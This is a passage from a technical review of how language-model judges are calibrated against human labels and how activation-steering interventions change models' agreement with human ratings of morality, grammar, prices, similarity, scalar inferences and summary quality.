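human labels. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.44 before the intervention and 0.29 after it, so the 100 labels are worth about 172 and 138. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. These thresholds need checking in each condition, since the judge here meets the target before the intervention but not after it.

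Three of Arawjo's other rules matter for interventions:

- People should label the responses to the same randomly chosen prompts in every condition, because the paired tests need complete sets.
- Nobody should adjust the judge's instructions after looking at the calibration labels. The judge would then fit those outputs better than the rest, and the correction would be too small.
- If the judge and people agree on all 30 labels, the method treats the judge as perfect. Adding two invented outputs per condition, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, leaves some uncertainty in the result without adding bias.

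### How steering studies have checked their judges

Checking a judge against people can rule it out, as it did in SteerCheck, but most checks are less decisive. AxBench (2025), a large benchmark of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, reports agreement of 0.57 between people and 0.58 between its judge and people. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but a single figure isn't enough to tell whether this is equally true for steered and unsteered text.

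Xu's October 2026 study of analogies comes closer to answering this. Fifteen people scored 90 explanations for the quality of their analogies, using the judge's five-point rubric and without knowing which were steered. The explanations came from three models, each in three conditions: a plain question, the same question with steering, and an explicit request for an analogy. The average human scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's, and the conditions came out in the same order on both.

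The averages for each condition look less reassuring. Xu reports the judge's scores for a larger set of 300 prompts per model, and the figures below are those scores averaged over the three models.

| | People (90 explanations) | Judge (300 prompts per model) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.32 | 2.73 |
| Steered | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Asked for an analogy | 3.80 | 4.07 |

The rubric gives 1 point to a text without any analogy. People followed this for the plain explanations, but the judge gave them nearly 3. If the gaps are similar on the larger set, steering raised human scores by 1.8 points and the judge's by only 0.6, so the judge's scores showed only about a third of the improvement. The two columns cover different texts, so this estimate is rough, but different prompts seem unlikely to explain a gap of 1.4 points in one condition and 0.2 in another. The rank correlation doesn't reflect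 such gaps.

The correlation was also weaker where steering had little effect. It was 0.81 for Qwen and 0.60 for Gemma, where steering raised the judge's score by about 0.8 points, and 0.50 for Llama, where the rise was 0.24. Xu plausibly attributes Llama's figure to the smaller differences between its texts, but with only 30 texts per model, chance may also have contributed. A judge can reach a good correlation on a mix of texts from very different conditions just by recognising which condition each text came from.

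In September 2026, Pan and colleagues asked annotators to compare pairs of answers instead of scoring them. Each pair contained a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question, in random order and not marked as steered or unsteered. Annotators chose the answer that put more emphasis on a named value, or called a tie. The 240 pairs came from two versions of steering, a simple version and one designed to prevent an increase in one value from affecting others. Kappa was 0.51 between the majority human choice and the judge's choice, and 0.41 among the three people who labelled every pair.

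As in the study by Huang and colleagues, comparing the judge with the majority makes it look better than it is. Pan and colleagues also excluded a fifth annotator whose answers had almost no relation to the other annotators' or the judge's. This person may well have been careless, but a study that tests the judge should not exclude people for disagreeing with it.

The human choices support only part of the judge's findings. According to the judge, the improved version was better mainly because it reduced spillover. When asked about emphasis on other values, the judge chose the steered answer 43% of the time for the improved version, down from 49% for the simple one, with ties counted as half. The human choices show no such reduction. The reported rates imply that people chose the steered answer in 9 of 66 such pairs for the improved version and 9 of 78 for the simple one. For the intended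 value, people did choose the steered answer more often with the improved version (16 of 49 pairs, compared with 7 of 47), but the difference is borderline. The human rates don't separate ties from choices of the unsteered answer, so they can't be used to calculate the judge's measure.

Blinding matters in both studies because raters who know which text is steered may look harder for the intended effect. Blinding is imperfect when the style reveals the condition, as several sentences in a row beginning with "imagine" might. Researchers can at least measure how often raters could tell by asking them to guess the condition after scoring.

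Sampling from every condition lets researchers estimate the gap between the judge and human labellers in each one. Neither study reports that gap on a common set of texts, although both collected human labels in every condition they compared. If the labelled texts were a random sample and nobody used them to tune the judge, those labels can serve as a separate calibration set for each condition, so the correction needs no further human labelling.

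## What experiments have found about interventions and agreement with people

An intervention can raise a model's agreement with people on one question and lower it on another. When Cho and colleagues altered the moral direction in a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, its moral ratings moved away from people's and its grammar ratings moved closer.

### Worse moral ratings, better grammar ratings

The 68 sentences vary independently in morality and grammar. People's moral and grammar ratings correlated at only 0.05, while Qwen's correlated at 0.46. For example, people gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop 8.22 for grammar, while Qwen gave it −3.77. Morality affected Qwen's grammar ratings, but bad grammar hardly affected its moral ratings, which correlated at 0.97 with people's.

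The human averages are a solid reference. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was 0.82 for morality and 0.66 for grammar. (Sixty-seven people answered each question for half of the sentences, which should give about 34 ratings per sentence and not the reported 41, but either number is enough for a stable average.)

Cho and colleagues used two more sets of items. The first has the same 17 actions, with a background object added at four price levels. In the sentence about donating a kidney, for example, the nurse's watch ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe. Models rated the object's economic value, and the researchers compared these ratings with the logarithm of its retail price, not with human judgements. The second set has 464 short moral scenarios with human ratings from five earlier papers.

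The researchers then reversed the moral component of the activations at every token, one layer at a time, and asked for the ratings again. In the middle layers, Qwen's correlation with human moral ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Judging by the starting value, this figure appears to come from the 464 scenarios. Its correlation with human grammar ratings rose, and its correlation with retail prices went from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same pattern.

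Cho and colleagues chose reversal over ordinary ablation using validation data that included the 464 scenarios, so the drop in moral agreement mainly confirms that they had found a setting that works. The effects on grammar and price ratings are more informative because they did not choose the setting for those effects.

Reversal could succeed where removal fails if the model carries moral information along several routes. Suppose the moral content of a sentence shifts its grammar rating by two points, and half of that influence passes through the moral direction. Removing the direction would leave a one-point shift from the other routes, and reversing it would cancel that shift by adding one point the other way. Cho and colleagues also suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly, though they are not certain why single ablation failed. The moral ratings fit this explanation.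 If the direction were the model's only source of moral information, reversing it should have made the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's strongly negative, but the correlation was 0.68.

If that is right, the grammar ratings improved because one moral signal offset another. The experiment would still show that moral information interferes with grammar ratings, but it would not show how the model would rate grammar without that information.

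### How firm is the rise from 0.20 to 0.55?

With 68 independent sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.42 around the first correlation and from 0.36 to 0.70 around the second. Williams' test gives a p-value of about 0.001 if the price ratings before and after the intervention correlate with each other at 0.5, and about 0.02 if they don't correlate at all. A Bonferroni correction for Qwen's 28 layers lowers the threshold to 0.0018, and only the first p-value would be below it.

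Reporting the best layer also inflates the gain. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5 and no layer had a real effect, the best of 28 would still appear to raise the correlation by up to about 0.2. If each of the 17 actions counted only once, the interval around 0.55 would run from 0.09 to 0.82. Part of the rise is probably real, because it appeared in three models, but its size is very uncertain.

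The test that Cho and colleagues used doesn't settle this. They computed each correlation on 34 items, repeated this 1,000 times and compared the results with the baseline using a t-test. If they treated the repetitions as separate evidence, as their description suggests, then enough repetitions would make any difference significant, even though they all use the same 68 sentences. They also required the change to exceed the change on a control task and corrected for multiple comparisons, but these steps address other problems. For the control ratings they used a paired bootstrap over items, which would have suited the main results too.

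Those control ratings were of the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of kinds of weather. Altering the moral direction did not significantly change how well the models' answers matched people's on these ratings, so it is unlikely that the intervention simply damaged the models' ability to use a rating scale. Altering the grammar and economic directions also affected moral ratings less than altering the moral direction affected grammar and economic ratings, which is some evidence that the choice of direction matters. A stricter control would reverse an unrelated direction along which the activations vary just as much.

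"Moral" may also be the wrong name for the direction, since good deeds tend to be pleasant to read about and terrible ones unpleasant. Cho and colleagues checked this with morally neutral scenes, such as the first warm morning after a long winter or a grinding noise that goes on all night. Pleasantness explained little of the confusion about grammar. In Qwen2.5 7B, ratings of the scenes' pleasantness and grammar correlated at 0.21, compared with 0.48 for morality and grammar on the original sentences. For prices, the correlation was 0.85 with pleasantness and 0.73 with morality. In another set, which separated pleasantness from morality more clearly, moral and price ratings still correlated at 0.46 after a statistical adjustment for pleasantness. Morality therefore seems to matter for prices, but pleasantness could account for much of the jump to 0.55.

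Improving grammar ratings may not require editing activations. When Cho and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before rating, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was no longer significant in any of the 11 models that had shown it. The same prompt worked for prices in 15 of 19 models, though not in Qwen2.5 7B. Newer and larger models had little of this problem even without intervention. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings correlated at 0.98 with people's grammar ratings, and its price estimates correlated at 0.94 with log prices.

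### Accurate answers that fit people poorly

Studdiford and colleagues compared several ways of making a model judge similarity by size or by kind. They used 46 objects (25 artefacts and 21 fruits and vegetables), with similar size ranges in both groups. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

Two of the methods only changed the prompt. One instructed the model to judge by size or by kind, and the other showed it 15 worked examples. The other three methods changed the activations:

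- A task vector is the whole activation at the last token of a prompt with worked examples. The researchers copied it into the same position in a prompt without examples.
- For a mean-difference vector, they subtracted activations for examples sorted by kind from activations for examples sorted by size (or the reverse), and added the difference to the model's activations.
- With a sparse autoencoder, they found the entry that was most active on 20 prompts about size or kind, and added 50 times its direction.

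They measured accuracy against the objects' real diameters and categories, and used Procrustes analysis to measure the fit to the human similarity map. The figures below are correlations (the square root of R²) for Gemma 2 9B, the only model they tested with all the methods.

| Method | Fit to people's judgements of kind | Fit to people's judgements of size |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.71 | 0.55 |
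| Instruction | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Worked examples | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Task vector | 0.54 | not significant |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.52 | not significant |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Prompting was much more accurate than the three internal methods. For size, its odds of producing a correct answer were about 15 times as high. Yet telling the model to judge by size did not change how well it fit people's size judgements, compared with the neutral prompt. The same instruction lowered the fit from 0.57 to 0.34 in Qwen and raised it from 0.50 to 0.63 in the larger Gemma.

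Accuracy and fit can differ in this way because accuracy is measured against actual size and fit against human judgements. A model that places a grape closer in size to a cherry than to a yoga ball is scored as correct, whatever else it does. But people judging size may still place an orange slightly closer to an apple than to a ball of the same diameter, which gives the human map a second dimension unrelated to size. If size accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the human map, a model that matches the size dimension perfectly but has the same amount of variation in the other dimension, all of it noise, would correlate with the human map at only about 0.67.

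This may also explain the surprisingly good fit under the neutral prompt. With that prompt, Gemma 2 9B was apparently no better than chance at judging size but very good at judging kind. If people's size judgements partly reflect kind, a model's answers can resemble them without depending on size.

On kind, all three internal methods produced a worse fit than the neutral prompt, but the prompt format also differed, which may account for part of the difference. The neutral prompt contained a sentence of instructions, whereas the examples behind the internal methods were bare lists of objects. Studdiford and colleagues also chose the layers for task vectors and mean-difference vectors by accuracy on separate prompts. Using separate prompts is good practice for measuring accuracy, but another layer might have given a better fit. The sparse autoencoder had only one available layer, and its most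 active entry on prompts about size does not necessarily represent size.

The significance tests are hard to interpret. The reported p-values match a correlation over 19 points rather than 46 objects. They also test whether each fit differs from zero, which is weak evidence of agreement because even unrelated maps fit each other slightly. Testing the difference between two methods would require resampling the judgements or the objects. The study gives good evidence that prompting produced more accurate judgements in these three models, but weaker evidence about which method makes a model's judgements more like a person's.

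### When steering loses the order of the items

"Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" usually suggests that not all of them do. Linguists call this a scalar inference, and its strength depends on the words. People readily go from "some" to "not all", but rarely from "warm" to "not hot". Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, tested whether steering preserves such differences. (This is not the Cho of the moral sentences.)

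The study covers 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words from four earlier experiments with people. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 100 sets of three sentences: one with the weaker word, one with the stronger word and one that denies the stronger word. Cho recorded activations for these sentences in Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. With the pair "some" and "all", for example, Cho subtracted the "all" activations from the "not all" activations to get a steering direction, then added a multiple of it to the "some" activations. If the result was closer to "not all" than to "all" by cosine similarity, Cho counted the item as having the inference from "some" to "not all".

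Uniform steering, which applies the same strength to every item, raised the share of inferences by 80 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the group of words. The share rose at least as much for pairs such as "intelligent" and "brilliant", for which people rarely draw the inference, as it did for "some" and "all". The items also lost their original order. The rank correlation between their shares before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05 and was not significant in any model.

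As a remedy, Cho sorted the pairs into five grades, from A for the strongest inferences to E for the weakest, and steered the higher grades more strongly. In Llama 3, the share of inferences rose by 83 percentage points for grade A, 79 for B, 30 for C, 4 for D and almost nothing for E. The rank correlation with the unsteered shares was significant in all four models, ranging from 0.27 to 0.39.

The steps from A to E don't show that the models had learned how people differ between words, because the grades, which were based on human findings, set the strength of the steering and so largely determined the size of the effect. The rank correlation doesn't measure agreement with people either, since it compares each model with its own unsteered state. Because the dose largely determines the result under graded steering, a correlation of 0.38 mostly reflects how closely the unsteered model already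 followed the grades.

The collapse under uniform steering may also have occurred simply because the push was too strong. If three items lie 1, 2 and 3 units short of the point where they count as inferences, a push of 5 units carries all three across, and the count no longer reflects their order. A push of 2.5 units would carry only two across and preserve part of the order. Graded steering used the full dose only for grade A, so it differed from uniform steering in its average strength as well as in how it distributed that strength across items. Further experiments could separate these explanations by testing a weaker uniform push with the same overall effect as graded steering, and by assigning the five doses to items at random.

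Cho changed recorded activations but never fed them back into the models. No model answered a question under steering, so we don't know whether steered models would interpret sentences more as people do. Adding the difference between "not all" and "all" to a sentence's activations will bring them closer to "not all" almost by construction. The experiment does show that a rise in an average can hide the loss of all differences between items.

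### Better agreement from an unchanged judge

Agreement can also rise without any change to the model. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score the 1,600 SummEval summaries on each of the four qualities. The reference label was the median of the three experts' ratings. The team also recorded the judges' activations at the last token before the score and broke them down with sparse autoencoders.

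They split the summaries into 1,280 for training and 320 for testing. In the training set, they looked for entries that were active more often for summaries the experts had rated well than for those rated badly, or the reverse. They found 42 to 87 such entries for each quality in Gemma and 44 to 75 in Qwen. When they shuffled the expert ratings, only a handful of entries passed the same test, so most of the original ones track the ratings. They then trained a probe, a simple regression that predicts the expert rating from these entries.

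The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for Gemma 3. The last column gives the average agreement between each expert and the median of the other two.

| Quality | Reported score | Judge's output, refitted | Probe on activations | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
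| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 | 0.416 |

The probes agreed with the experts more closely than the reported scores did in seven of the eight combinations of judge and quality, the exception being consistency in Gemma. For relevance, the probes' advantage was less than twice its bootstrap standard deviation in both judges.

Agreement on fluency rose the most, from an alpha of −0.419 to 0.558, but most of that rise has little to do with hidden knowledge. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma matched the experts' score on only 13%, usually because it scored lower. The prompt's definition of fluency mentions capitalisation errors, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, which may explain the lower scores. Gemma's unrounded scores still had a modest positive rank correlation with the expert ratings (Kendall's tau-b of 0.25), so it ordered the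 summaries better than the negative alpha suggests.

To separate the two effects, Haldar and colleagues trained another regression on only the judge's output, the probabilities it gave to the scores from 1 to 5. This raised alpha to 0.380, so about four-fifths of the improvement comes from learning how the experts use the scale. The other fifth, from 0.380 to 0.558, is the evidence that the activations contain information missing from the output. It is about five times its bootstrap standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In Qwen, refitting the output accounts for about 70% of the improvement on fluency.

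The bootstrap somewhat understates the uncertainty because it treats the summaries as independent, although 16 systems wrote them about the same 100 articles. The random split also put summaries from the same system in both sets, so a probe could have learned to recognise good and bad systems. Haldar and colleagues checked this with a regression on 13 surface features, such as length and punctuation. Its alpha never exceeded 0.138, which makes it less likely that the probes relied on recognising systems.

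None of this is a causal intervention, because the probe changes how researchers read the judge but not the scores it gives. The probe also learned from expert ratings of 1,280 summaries, whereas the judge had seen none. Haldar and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since Gemma may never use these entries when it produces a score. Testing this would require raising or lowering the entries while the judge is running and measuring whether and in which direction its reported scores move.

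Measuring agreement using a reported score before an intervention and a probe's prediction afterwards could show a large rise even if the intervention did nothing.

### Where agreement rose, and what the controls can support

| Change | Reference | Result | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral direction reversed (Cho and colleagues) | Human moral ratings | Fell from 0.92 to 0.68 | Unrelated ratings, other directions |
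| Same | Human grammar ratings | Rose in the middle layers | Same |
| Same | Retail prices | Rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer | Same, but pleasantness is a rival explanation |
| Mean-difference vector for kind, Gemma 2 9B (Studdiford and colleagues) | Human similarity map | 0.52, against 0.71 with a neutral prompt | Neutral prompt in a different format |
| Uniform steering (Cho) | The model's own unsteered order | Order lost | Graded doses, but at a different average strength |
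| Probe in place of the reported score, fluency, Gemma 3 (Haldar and colleagues) | Expert ratings | Rose from −0.419 to 0.558 | Refitted output, shuffled labels, surface features |

The grammar study is the clearest case of an internal change bringing a model's answers closer to human judgements. It used the same sentences and human ratings before and after the change, and results on control tasks stayed roughly the same. However, it lacked comparison directions at a matched dose, which SteerCheck had for a different outcome. The probe study has the best controls of the four for its own question, but that question is about what the activations contain.

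Agreement with people rose where it had started low, at 0.20 for Qwen's price ratings and below zero for Gemma's fluency scores. Qwen's moral ratings of the 68 sentences already correlated at 0.97 with people's, so nearly any effective change to them would have lowered agreement. A drop from such a high starting point is therefore weak evidence that an intervention worked as intended. Results from weak models may also not carry over to stronger ones that make fewer of the same mistakes.

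Simpler changes often did as well as internal interventions, or better. Step-by-step reasoning largely removed the confusion between morality and grammar, plain instructions beat every internal method on accuracy, and refitting the judge's output recovered most of the gain on fluency. A claim that an internal intervention is a good way to improve agreement should therefore include a comparison with the best prompt. These results don't count against editing activations to find out how a model reaches its judgements, which was the purpose of much of this work.
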